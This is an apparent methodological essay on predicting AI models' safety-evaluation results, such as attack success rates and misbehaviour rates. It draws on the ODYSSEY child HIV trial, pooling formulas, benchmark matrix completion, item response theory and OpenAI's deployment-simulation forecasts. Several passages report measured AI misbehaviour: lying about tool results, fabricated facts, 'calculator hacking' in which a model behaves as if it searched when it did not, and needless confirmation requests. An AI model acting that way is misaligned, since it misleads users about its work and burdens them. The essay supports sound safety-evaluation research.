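On average, the clinicians expected dolutegravir to do slightly better in the younger children, by 1 point in the first question and 2 in the second. Some said that carers supervise small children's medicine, and that the standard drugs for small children are harder to tolerate. The team left this expectation out of the analysis and kept the mean of δ at zero, because they wanted opinion to set the weight without moving the estimate directly. The choice made little difference, since a 2-point shift would have moved the final estimate by about 1.6.

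### Disagreement and the result

The team had decided in advance that if at least 80% of the clinicians chose weights within a 30-point range, the analysis that borrowed information would be the trial's main result for the younger children. Otherwise, the main result would come from the data on those 85 children alone. All thirteen clinicians chose weights within such a range.

Fixing the rule for agreement before asking anyone was good practice, but the rule was lenient. Two experts who gave weights of 60% and 90% would count as agreeing, even though the formula converts those weights to a σ_δ of about 6.4 points and almost zero, respectively. Turner and colleagues tried each clinician's weight on invented results in which the younger children did 7 points worse on dolutegravir and the older ones 2 points better. The median weight gave a 95% interval of −8% to 8%, which rules out a 10-point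 disadvantage, but the least trusting clinician's weight gave −9% to 12%, which does not.

The actual results were more favourable. *Once-daily dolutegravir-based antiretroviral therapy in infants and children living with HIV* (Amuge, Lugemwa and colleagues, 2022) reported that treatment failed in 12 of the 42 younger children on dolutegravir and 21 of the 43 on standard treatment. The older children's result comes from *Dolutegravir as First- or Second-Line Treatment for HIV-1 Infection in Children*.

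| Analysis | Difference in failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Younger children alone | −18% | −36% to 2% |
| Older children alone | −8% | −14% to −3% |
| Younger children, borrowing at 78% | −10% | −19% to −2% |
| All children merged | −9% | −14% to −3% |

The borrowed estimate is close to a simple weighted average, since 78% of −8 plus 22% of −18 is −10.2. Borrowing nearly halved the estimated benefit and more than halved the width of the interval. The younger children's own data showed only that dolutegravir was not unacceptably worse, whereas the borrowed analysis showed that it was better. That stronger conclusion depends on the weight. With a weight of 60% instead of 78%, the published figures would give a difference of about −12%, with an interval reaching roughly to zero. The trial report included the stand-alone and merged analyses beside the borrowed one, but gave no results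 for other elicited weights. Amuge and colleagues acknowledged that the clinical opinion on similarity "might not be reliable".

Later data fit the clinicians' judgement. Mujuru, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dolutegravir as First- or Second-line Treatment for Children With HIV*, followed the same children for longer. By 192 weeks, treatment had failed in an estimated 26% of the younger group on dolutegravir and 41% on standard treatment, a benefit of 15 points. In the older group, the figures were 18% and 31%, a benefit of 13 points. This support is weaker than it looks, because the younger group is largely the same 85 children as before, and with so few, a sizeable difference in benefit between the groups could go undetected.

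ODYSSEY's approach is also rare. *Bayesian analysis in confirmatory clinical trials* (Turner, Tweed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 large trials that used Bayesian methods for their main analysis. Fifteen had an informative prior, and only one built a prior from elicited opinion about a difference between subgroups.

### Protocols and ways of combining experts

Elicitation in general is much more common. In *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*, Morgan, Wason and colleagues (2025) reviewed 41 publications that used or proposed it for clinical trials, to elicit either a treatment's effect or how much to borrow from other data. Practice varied widely, with six methods of questioning experts and ten of combining their answers, and few publications gave any reason for the number of experts.

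Only 22 of the 41 studies reported training the experts beforehand (12 of the 14 on rare diseases and 10 of the other 27). Training can mean teaching some probability, running a practice question or handing out a dossier of existing evidence. Some researchers worry that a dossier makes experts feel they are sitting a test and should match the published results, but Morgan and colleagues consider training essential. In ODYSSEY, eight investigators had seen early data on drug levels in younger children before the interviews, and the team later concluded that all thirteen clinicians should have had the data.

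More than half of the publications used some version of SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, which supplies templates and software for running a session. Many asked experts to build a histogram by placing chips in bins, which people find intuitive, although the choice of bins can influence the answer. Others asked for quantiles, such as a value that the truth has only a 5% chance of falling below. One study simply asked an expert to rank earlier studies by their relevance to the new trial. AI experts might well find it easier to rank source models than to give a range, but an analyst can't get σ_δ from a ranking, because it shows which source is closest but not how close it is.

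*A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA (Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate)* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) recommends a protocol that can be run over video. Each of 10 to 20 experts gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate, and then states how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies within the limits. The experts see one another's answers without names, discuss why they differ and answer again privately, and these second answers are the ones used. Jiang and colleagues also advise recruiting experts with no part in the trial, whereas eleven of ODYSSEY's thirteen clinicians were its own investigators. This advice would be hard to follow for AI models, since the people who know most about how two models resemble each other usually work for the developer.

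According to Jiang and colleagues, the US FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) recommends elicitation in certain settings and advises researchers to register their plans before they begin.

The experts' answers then have to be combined, either through discussion or by formula. In SHELF, the experts talk until they agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer of their discussion would hold. Discussion can clear up misunderstandings, but a forceful participant can dominate it. Twelve of the reviewed publications used discussion and seventeen used a formula, most often one that gave every expert equal weight.

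The choice of pooling formula can matter a great deal when experts disagree. Suppose one expert expects an untested AI model to have an attack success rate near 5%, with a 95% range of 3% to 9%, and another expects a rate near 30%, with a range of 19% to 44%. Averaging their limits on the logit scale gives a range of 8% to 21%, which excludes both experts' best estimates. Linear pooling mixes the two distributions with equal weight and gives a range of 3% to 41%, which represents the experts' combined knowledge much more fairly.

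ODYSSEY took the median of the clinicians' weights. Morgan and colleagues count this among several "ad hoc" methods and say it is unclear how it allows for uncertainty. The criticism seems right, because thirteen clinicians who all chose 78% would have produced the same prior as thirteen whose choices varied widely around a median of 78%.

Another approach, Cooke's method, gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know. Jiang and colleagues consider the method impractical for rare diseases because so few quantities are known, but AI evaluation has plenty of published scores to use as seed questions. An organiser could hide a tested model's score, ask the experts to predict it from related models, and repeat this for dozens of models in an afternoon.

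### The same procedure for two AI models

Suppose an evaluator has tested model A, which complied with 40 of 400 harmful prompts, and wants to predict the attack success rate of model B, a closely related model with no result on this test. Following ODYSSEY's first question, the evaluator tells an expert to assume that A's true rate is exactly 10% and asks what rates for B would be surprisingly low and surprisingly high. The expert answers 5% and 19%, and is 90% sure that B's rate lies between them.

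On the logit scale the two limits are −2.94 and −1.45. Their midpoint is −2.20, which is the logit of 10%, so the expert has no view on whether B is safer than A. The conversion formula gives

σ_δ = (2.94 − 1.45) / (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.45.

A's rate is also uncertain because it is estimated from 400 prompts. Its standard error on the logit scale is 1/√(400 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 0.17. Adding the two variances gives a standard deviation of √(0.45² + 0.17²) = 0.48 for B's true rate, so B's 95% range is about 4% to 22%.

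The table repeats the calculation for other values of σ_δ. The last column gives the number of harmful prompts that would provide equally precise information if the evaluator could send them to B. Statisticians call this number the prior's effective sample size, and Jiang and colleagues suggest showing it to experts while they answer.

| Difference spread σ_δ | B's 95% range | Equivalent direct test of B |
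|---|---|---|
| 0 (A and B identical) | 7% to 13% | 400 prompts |
| 0.2 | 6% to 16% | about 160 prompts |
| 0.45 | 4% to 22% | about 48 prompts |
| 0.9 | 2% to 40% | about 13 prompts |

Doubling σ_δ from 0.45 to 0.9 turns a moderately useful prediction into one that would support hardly any decision. Even the original judgement adds little. In the earlier example, four tested models gave a range of 5% to 25% for a fifth without any expert judgement, although that calculation treated the between-group spread as known. To clearly improve on that range, an expert has to be confident of a closer resemblance than a σ_δ of 0.45 implies.

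An evaluator might instead ask experts directly for a weight, as ODYSSEY's third question did. Neelon (2010) used power priors, in which each observation from the source counts as a fraction of an observation. Some versions estimate the fraction from the data, but with large datasets these can discount the source far more than the analyst wants, so Neelon suggested considering a fixed fraction based on expert opinion about the source's relevance. In ODYSSEY, 707 older children counted as 301, a fraction of 43%.

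With AI models, a fixed fraction can make the predicted range much too narrow, because source tests are easy to enlarge. In the example, A's 400 prompts count as about 48, or 12%. If the evaluator ran A on 4,000 prompts and kept the same fraction, B's range would shrink to 8% to 13%, although nobody had learned anything new about how B differs from A. With σ_δ held at 0.45, the range would be 4% to 21%, almost unchanged. An expert's σ_δ can therefore be reused when the size of the source test changes, but the fraction should not be.

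### A target with no data of its own

ODYSSEY had data on 85 younger children, so a clinician who doubted that they resembled the older ones could give the younger children's data more weight. Model B has no results. In the weight formula, an untested target has an infinite σ₁, so the source gets 100% of the weight whatever the expert says about similarity. An expert who doubts that B resembles A can therefore only widen B's range, whose centre stays at 10%.

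If B complied with 8 of 40 prompts in a short test, the prior and the test would carry similar weight. The estimate would rise from 10% to about 15%, with a range of 9% to 25%.

The assumption that δ has a mean of zero also becomes much more important. Suppose the expert had said 3% to 12% because B had extra safety training. The difference spread is still about 0.45, but the expert's central estimate is now 6%. An analyst who copied ODYSSEY would ignore that estimate and centre the prediction on 10%. Using the estimate seems more sensible when B has no data, but the expert is then forecasting B's result as well as judging similarity, and any error in the forecast directly affects the prediction. In either case, it is tempting to overrate the similarity. *Bayesian adaptive design for pediatric clinical trials* warns that investigators who overrate the relevance of adult data will need more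 children to show that a drug doesn't work. An evaluator who borrows too heavily from a safe model will likewise need more evidence to recognise an unsafe one.

The clinicians also had an easier judgement to make. They compared a treatment's effect in two groups, and the effect can be similar even when the underlying rates differ. At 96 weeks, standard treatment had failed in 22% of the older children and 48% of the younger ones, a gap of 1.2 on the logit scale. Predicting the younger children's failure rate from the older children's with a σ_δ of 0.45 would have given a 95% range of about 10% to 41%, which excludes the observed rate (though with only 43 children the true rate could have been as low as 35%). Predicting model B's attack success rate from model A's is harder than the clinicians' task in the same way, because it also means predicting a rate from another rate. Predicting how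 much a new system prompt changes B's rate from how much it changed A's would be closer to ODYSSEY, provided that someone had tested B without the prompt.

### Pairwise judgements that contradict one another

Any positive σ_δ makes sense with one source and one target, but judgements about three models must also be consistent with each other. Suppose model B is a fine-tuned version of model A, and B's safety training closely followed that of model C. The expert puts the correlation between the true values of A and B at 0.9 based on their weights, and the correlation between B and C at 0.9 based on their safety training. A and C have little in common, so the expert puts their correlation at 0.1.

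Each answer is reasonable alone, but the last is far below 0.62, the lowest value that the other two allow. To see why the three can't all hold, let every true value have variance τ², and consider θ_A + θ_C − 2θ_B, which is zero when B lies exactly halfway between A and C. Its variance is

τ² × (1 + 1 + 4 + 2×0.1 − 4×0.9 − 4×0.9) = −τ².

No quantity can have a negative variance, so these three correlations don't form a valid covariance matrix. B can't vary closely with both A and C if A and C vary largely independently of each other.

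An analyst might not notice the contradiction. If A and C have been measured perfectly, the prediction formula for several sources gives B a variance of −0.47τ², and the software will probably stop with an error. But sampling error in A and C adds to the matrix that the formula inverts, and enough of it makes B's variance positive, so the output looks like an ordinary prediction. This happens with tests of fewer than about 115 prompts if τ is 0.43 and the rates are near 10%.

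Software can also repair the matrix automatically. One common method sets the negative eigenvalue to zero and rescales the result, which here changes the correlations to about 0.76, 0.76 and 0.15. These are only just valid, and they imply that anyone who knew the true values of A and C would know B's exactly, a certainty the expert never expressed. It would be better to show the expert the contradiction and ask which of the three answers to change.

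Checking every pair soon becomes impractical, since twenty models form 190 pairs and the 82 models in Helm and colleagues' collection form 3,321. An evaluator could instead ask experts to place each model on a few scales, such as how much of its training it shares with a given family and how heavily its developer trained it to refuse. Standard formulas such as the Gaussian kernel, which make correlation fall smoothly with distance on those scales, always give a valid correlation matrix. The experts then have to choose the right scales and decide how much each one matters for the evaluation.

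## Predicting the scores of a new model from the scores of others

Experts can guess how models differ by placing them on a few scales, but an analyst can also work out the scales from published scores. If models that do well on one test nearly always do well on another, the analyst can predict a model's missing score from its existing scores, without anyone judging which models are alike. In 2026, several groups published tools that do this. Expert judgments of similarity are worth collecting only where they improve these tools' predictions.

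### Filling in a table of scores

BenchPress, a tool from Microsoft Research, treats prediction as filling the gaps in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, started with public scores for 188 models and 316 benchmarks, then dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with scores for fewer than 8 models. This left 84 models, all already well tested, and 133 benchmarks, with scores in 2,604 cells, or 23.3% of the table.

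BenchPress converts percentage scores to logits, then rescales each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It approximates the rescaled score of model m on benchmark b by

x̂_mb = x̄_m + x̄_b − x̄ + u_m1 v_b1 + u_m2 v_b2.

Here x̄_m is the average of the model's known scores, x̄_b is the benchmark's average and x̄ is the average of the whole table. The two products allow for models with different strengths. Each model has two numbers (the u's) and so does each benchmark (the v's), and a model gets a higher prediction on benchmarks whose numbers match its own. Mathematicians say that a table built from two such products has rank 2, so the method is called rank-2 matrix completion. The computer chooses the u's and v's that minimise

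Σ (x_mb − x̂_mb)² + λ ( Σ u² + Σ v² ), with λ = 0.1,

where the first sum covers only the filled cells. It then applies the formula to the empty cells and converts the results back to percentages.

This is a form of partial pooling. The penalty λ has the same effect as a normal prior centred on zero, so the u's of a model with few scores stay close to zero, while those of a model with many scores can move further away. All the models help to determine the v's. BenchPress shrinks every part except x̄_m, the model's overall level, which is a plain average even if the model has only one known score.

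Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried other ranks and found that rank two gave the lowest error on hidden scores. The first factor tracks general capability, and all the benchmarks load on it with the same sign. The second separates kinds of task, with coding and long documents towards one end and competition mathematics and web search towards the other.

To measure accuracy, they hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them. The median error was 4.6 percentage points. The average model has 31 scores in the table, so this is the accuracy to expect when about 15 are known. Individual predictions can be much worse. A range had to be about 27 points wide to contain 90% of the hidden scores. The table below compares predictors on the same kind of test.

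| Predictor | Median error (points) |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's average score | 10.0 |
| Observational scaling laws | 5.9 |
| BenchPress | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5, with names hidden | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.5, with names visible | 3.5 |

This low-dimensional approach comes partly from observational scaling laws, which Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto published in 2024. Their method summarises each model by a few capability measures, calculated from a fixed set of standard benchmarks, and uses them to predict performance on harder tasks. It needs nearly complete scores on the fixed set, so it is at a disadvantage on a table with so many gaps. Zeng and Papailiopoulos consider it better suited than BenchPress to predicting the scores of a model stronger than any that already has results.

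More complex methods of filling in the table have not clearly done better. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, trained a neural network on more than a million artificial tables. The network beat a simpler statistical method on two collections of benchmark scores, including BenchPress data, and lost to it on two others. It also gives a full predictive distribution for each missing cell, which an evaluator would want, but Saha and colleagues left testing those distributions to future work.

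BenchPress is much less useful for safety. The table has one benchmark labelled as safety, whose highest correlation with any other benchmark was 0.62, with a coding test. That was the lowest such figure among the 132 benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos could compare, and the median was 0.97. The median is inflated, because some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common. A good set of capability scores may therefore be little help in predicting an attack success rate.

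### How many scores a new model needs

The table in the test above included models released after the target. Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a stricter test on 27 models released between January and November 2025. For each one, they fitted BenchPress only to older models, revealed one, five or ten randomly chosen scores of the new model, and predicted the rest. The median error fell from 9.20 points with one known score to 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

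The figure for ten revealed scores is too optimistic because Zeng and Papailiopoulos counted each revealed score as a prediction with zero error, and many of the 27 models had only 20 to 40 scores in total. Grok 3 Beta had 21, so revealing ten automatically made almost half its errors zero, and its median error was 0.5. The results for the three models with the most scores are less biased.

| Known scores | All 27 models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (79 scores) | GPT-5 (67 scores) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (65 scores) |
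|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 14.0 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Even for these three, a few results help a lot. A single result helps much less, plausibly because BenchPress takes the model's overall level from that score without shrinking it.

When a new model has no scores, BenchPress can only predict the benchmark's average, because x̄_m is undefined and no data pull the u's away from zero. That average had a median error of about 10 points in the earlier test. The error would probably be larger for a new model, since new models tend to outperform the older ones that make up the average. In hierarchical-model terms, the new model isn't exchangeable with the old ones. An analyst could partly correct for this by adding release date as a group-level predictor.

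### Which other models help

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also removed parts of the table to see which ones the predictions depended on. The table below gives the p-value for each test, which is the probability of a change in error at least this large if the removal made no difference. They counted an effect as clear only if the p-value was below 0.01 for both percentage errors and errors in points.

| What they removed | p-value (percentage error) | p-value (points) |
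|---|---|---|
| Models correlated at 0.95 or more with the target model | < 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Three quarters of the scores that the closest model shares with the target | 0.033 | 0.309 |
| All other models from the target's developer | 0.011 | 0.094 |
| Half of the target model's remaining scores | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| More recent models (using the oldest third of the table, not the middle third) | 0.002 | 0.002 |
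| Benchmarks correlated at 0.85 or more with the target benchmark | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Three quarters of the scores that the closest benchmark shares with the target | 0.209 | 0.035 |
| All other benchmarks on the same topic | 0.832 | 0.725 |
| Three quarters of the target benchmark's remaining scores | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

Removing the models whose scores closely tracked the target model's made the predictions worse. Removing other models from the target's developer had no clear effect, and neither did removing benchmarks on the same topic. This casts some doubt on expert-judged similarity, because experts might judge similarity by developer and topic.

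Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that BenchPress relies on similar patterns of scores and not on who made the model. That is true of BenchPress, which never receives the developer's name, but their tests are weak evidence about whether one developer's models are alike. One of the two p-values narrowly missed the threshold, and a p-value doesn't give the size of an effect. More importantly, BenchPress had half of the target model's scores in these tests. Those scores already provide most of the information that the developer's name might, so the name could matter more for a model with no scores.

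The kind of similarity that did help, correlation between models' scores, also can't be measured for an untested model, because that requires the model's own scores. An expert would have to predict which other models' scores will correlate with them.

Prediction errors were also smaller for models trained to reason step by step before answering and for models with higher scores. Model size had no clear effect, though the sizes of only 25 models were public.

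### Item response theory

BenchPress works with total scores. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, works with the answer to each question. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that model m gives the right answer to question j satisfies

logit(P) = a_j (θ_m − b_j).

Here θ_m is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty and a_j is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates able models from less able ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If the discrimination is 1.5, the chance is 82% for a model one unit above the difficulty and 18% for a model one unit below it.

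Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied item response theory to 192 AI models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts. The "right" answer is the one the benchmark rewards, which for a harmful request is usually a refusal. They gave each AI model's ability a standard normal prior, so the method is a hierarchical model with μ fixed at 0 and τ at 1, and an AI model that has answered no prompts gets exactly the prior. They also pooled the prompts by putting priors on difficulty and discrimination. When they refitted the statistical model to a different half of the AI models, the 25 most discriminating prompts in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, kept 68% of their estimated discrimination with these priors and 28% without them.

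Three factors explained 77% of the variation in these models' abilities on the eight benchmarks, and a single factor explained 47%, so one "safety" score would describe the models badly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench also tended to refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8. Someone predicting an attack success rate can therefore learn a lot from a test of excessive refusals, but very little from a test of truthfulness.

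The benchmarks' names do not reliably indicate which ones share a factor. Five of the eight measure whether models refuse harmful requests, but only three belong to the refusal factor. AdvBench instead shares a factor with Health-ORSC, a test about health requests. These are the only two benchmarks that score answers by searching for set phrases, so their shared factor may partly reflect the scoring method.

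Item response theory can also shorten a test, because it shows which prompts are informative. An adaptive test chooses each prompt according to the model's answers so far, and a prompt is most informative when the model has about a 50% chance of passing it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on models they had left out when estimating the prompts' parameters. About ten adaptively chosen prompts estimated the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random prompts. The advantage shrank with longer tests, and at 50 prompts random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applied adaptive testing to six safety benchmarks and also found that it could make tests much shorter.

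The left-out models were a random quarter of the collection, so many had close relatives among the rest. Scores for a new kind of model might be harder to predict. The team's plain-language summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* warns that future models and new settings will need their own calibration.

An expert's judgement could replace the standard normal prior. If the expert thinks that an untested model resembles model A, the analyst can centre the prior for its ability on A's and use the difference spread σ_δ as the standard deviation. Suppose σ_δ is 0.5 and A's ability is known exactly. The prior's precision, which is one over its variance, then rises from 1 to 4. A perfectly chosen prompt with a discrimination of 1.5 adds 1.5² × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.56, to the precision. The expert's judgement therefore adds about as much precision as five such prompts.

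### Comparing models by their answers

Two models with the same score may have answered very differently, and the text of their answers may help to predict how they will do elsewhere. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, used stored answers from earlier evaluations to measure similarity between models. (Helm also led the jailbreak study with 100 system prompts.) A separate AI model converts every question and answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity between models i and j is then

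A_ij = Σ k_Q(q, q′) k_R(r, r′) / Σ k_Q(q, q′).

The sums run over all pairs of questions (q, q′), where model i answered q with r and model j answered q′ with r′. The function k_Q measures how similar the two questions are, and k_R measures how similar the two answers are. Pairs of similar questions get the most weight, so the method can compare two models that never received the same question. It then places the models in an eight-dimensional space and predicts the target's score from the five nearest models that have a score on the task.

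The team tested this on two public collections of results. They hid half of the scores and half of the answers underlying the remaining scores, and excluded all other models made by the target model's developer. The table gives the average error on the hidden scores, in percentage points. These figures aren't comparable with the 4.6 points for BenchPress, which is a median, because large errors affect averages more than medians.

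| Collection | Matrix completion | Stored answers | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, 93 models | 10.5 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| HELM, 10 models | 13.9 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Every Eval Ever, 45 models | 9.6 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Every Eval Ever, 10 models | 10.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

Stored answers helped most when there were few models to learn from. With all 93 models in HELM, the improvement over matrix completion was too small to rule out chance.

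This is pooling with similarity measured instead of judged by an expert. The five nearest models serve as the sources, and the rest get no weight. Because the team excluded the target's relatives, the results also show that models from other developers can be useful sources. But the target's position on the map comes from its own answers to other tasks, so an expert would have to choose the position of a model that has answered nothing.

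### Language models as forecasters

A language model can act as the expert. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) asked language models to predict a score from a written description of the task, the model and the test conditions, and to rate their confidence on a scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". An analyst would still need to convert those phrases to a standard deviation before using them for pooling.

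To predict each hidden score, Zeng and Papailiopoulos showed GPT-5.5 the target model's known scores and the results of the five models whose scores correlated best with the target's. With the real names of models and benchmarks visible, GPT-5.5's median error was 3.50 points, clearly better than BenchPress's 4.63. When they replaced the names with labels such as "Benchmark A", the error rose to 4.70.

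The names may have helped because they let GPT-5.5 draw on information about what the benchmarks measure and how good the models were generally thought to be. But the hidden scores were all public, so GPT-5.5 may also have reproduced some of them from its training data. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and only the first would carry over to a new model with no published scores.

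Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, came closer to separating them. They entered a competition to predict whether an AI system will answer each question of an unseen benchmark correctly, starting before the system has answered any. Claude Opus 5.5 received the system's name, some public facts about it and a few sample questions, and estimated its accuracy. The estimate then served as a prior. They first moved it a quarter of the way towards 50% and then counted it as four answers:

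prediction = (number correct + 4m) / (number answered + 4),

where m is the adjusted estimate. If Claude's estimate is 80%, m is 72.5%. If the system then gets three of its first six questions right, the prediction falls to 59%.

On 277 combinations of a system and a benchmark, Claude's estimate was about as accurate as four graded answers from the system itself, with a 90% interval of zero to ten answers. On 400 further combinations, it was as accurate as eight. This is a real but small gain when no answers exist. In the made-up example of four tested models and an untested fifth, pooling helped about as much as testing the fifth model on 40 prompts.

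Most of the gain seems to depend on knowing the particular system. Given two systems on the same benchmark, Claude picked the one with the higher score 82% of the time, and did about as well when given only their names. On eight benchmarks released after its training ended, it was only 2 percentage points more accurate than the rule of picking the newer system, which could be due to chance.

Systems released after the end of training were also harder to rank. Claude beat the newer-system rule by 8 points, mainly because it rated models from Anthropic and OpenAI above those of other developers. It did no better than the rule when ranking only those two companies' systems. A simple regression on the release date, the developer and words in the name such as "mini" and "pro" came within 3 points of Claude. The new systems' published scores on other benchmarks were the best predictor, ranking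 83% of pairs correctly.

A human expert may know things about a new model that Claude couldn't, such as how its developer trained it. But an expert who knows only the model's name and its developer's reputation would probably add little to a regression that uses the same facts.

### Adding judgement when there are no scores

Expert judgement could help most when a model has no scores, because matrix completion and methods that use stored answers both need results or answers from that model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge this limitation in BenchPress. They suggest calculating a new model's similarity to others from published facts such as its size, architecture and training data, but they haven't tested the idea.

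The same change to BenchPress would work with experts' judgements. Let u_i be the pair of numbers that BenchPress has fitted for source i, and let s_i be a weight that is larger when experts judge the source to be more similar to the target. The analyst chooses the target's pair u to minimise

λ|u|² + Σ s_i |u − u_i|².

Setting the slope to zero gives

u = Σ s_i u_i / (λ + Σ s_i).

If the experts see no similarity to any source, every s_i is zero and so is u, as in the original method. With one source, λ = 0.1 and s = 0.3, each of the target's numbers is three quarters of the source's. This weight has the same form as the shrinkage weight in the simplest hierarchical model, with s corresponding to 1/σ_δ².

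The analyst would need a similar prior for the target's overall level, x̄_m, and that prior would probably matter more. General capability accounts for most of the differences between models in the BenchPress table, so judging that the target is "about as capable as model A" is more valuable than judging that it is "better at coding than at mathematics". The release date already provides a rough substitute for the first judgement.

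*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) combined matrix completion with lineage, a kind of similarity that doesn't come from scores. Lineage is the record of which models developers made by fine-tuning or merging others. In an experiment on models of one family and one size, the combined method's predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the true results, compared with 0.37 for averaging over related models without matrix completion.

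Averaging did better than the combined method on GPQA, which tests scientific knowledge, and on a test of complex reasoning. On a test of following instructions, however, its correlation was only 0.18, against 0.70 for the combined method. Fine-tuned models seem to keep much of the knowledge of their parent models but less of the way they respond to instructions. Attack success rates may be more like instruction-following scores in this respect, because developers also use fine-tuning to train models to refuse. If so, an expert who judged two models similar because one descends from the other would be more reliable about their science scores than about their safety.

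## Predicting behaviour in a deployment setting that has not been tested

When a tested model moves to a new deployment setting, the forecaster needs to predict only what the move will change. The new users may send a different mix of requests or write in another language, and the model may have different tools.

A new mix of requests can change the overall rate of misbehaviour even if the model treats each kind of request exactly as before. If π_k is the share of requests of kind k and r_k is the model's rate of misbehaviour on them, the overall rate is

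R = Σ π_k r_k.

Suppose a model misbehaves on 0.1% of ordinary requests and 20% of malicious ones. Its overall misbehaviour rate R is 0.12% if one request in 1,000 is malicious, and 0.5% if one in 50 is. An evaluator who knows the new mix of requests can recalculate R from the same two rates. New tools and new languages are harder to allow for, because they change r_k, the misbehaviour rate for each type of request.

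Developers already judge how similar two settings are. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with extra computation running in parallel. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could materially affect the risk. In effect, it sets the difference spread σ_δ close to zero for most evaluations and doesn't use GPT-5.5's results to predict Pro's on the rest.

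### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used past ChatGPT conversations, which provide a realistic mix of requests, to predict how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT. The paper deals with a new model in an existing product, but the same method would work for a new setting if an evaluator had some conversations from it.

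The method starts with a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. For each message, the team keeps the conversation up to that point and discards everything after it. The new model then writes the next reply in an environment meant to match the real product. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The team then sets fixed grading instructions for each category of misbehaviour, and another model uses them to label the replies. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that category. After release, the team applies the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecasts.

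Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven were harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the rest were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. They excluded business customers, developers using the API, users who had not agreed to the use of their data, and conversations with attached files. The rates were all low, and GPT-5.4's ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

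OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and real rates across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases). The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, but the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. GPT-5.4's worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, a 21-fold underestimate of the real rate of 35.2.

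The correlation makes the forecasts look better than they are, because some categories are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's real rates.

### Assuming that nothing changes

Predicting that a new version of a model will have the same rates as its predecessor is complete pooling on a single source. This takes no extra work and no expert, so any similarity judgement about the new version should have to predict better than this. The table compares this method with the simulation for some of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

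| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would be more accurate than this baseline, but the results did not support it. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score measures how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were right, so common categories affect it most. The simulation's better score on lying about tools almost exactly offset its worse score on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking then put it slightly behind the baseline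 overall.

The simulation beat the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues put most weight on those 11, which is reasonable, since a developer mainly wants warning of changes. But nobody knows before release which categories will change that much. Selecting them afterwards also handicaps the baseline, which is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every one of them.

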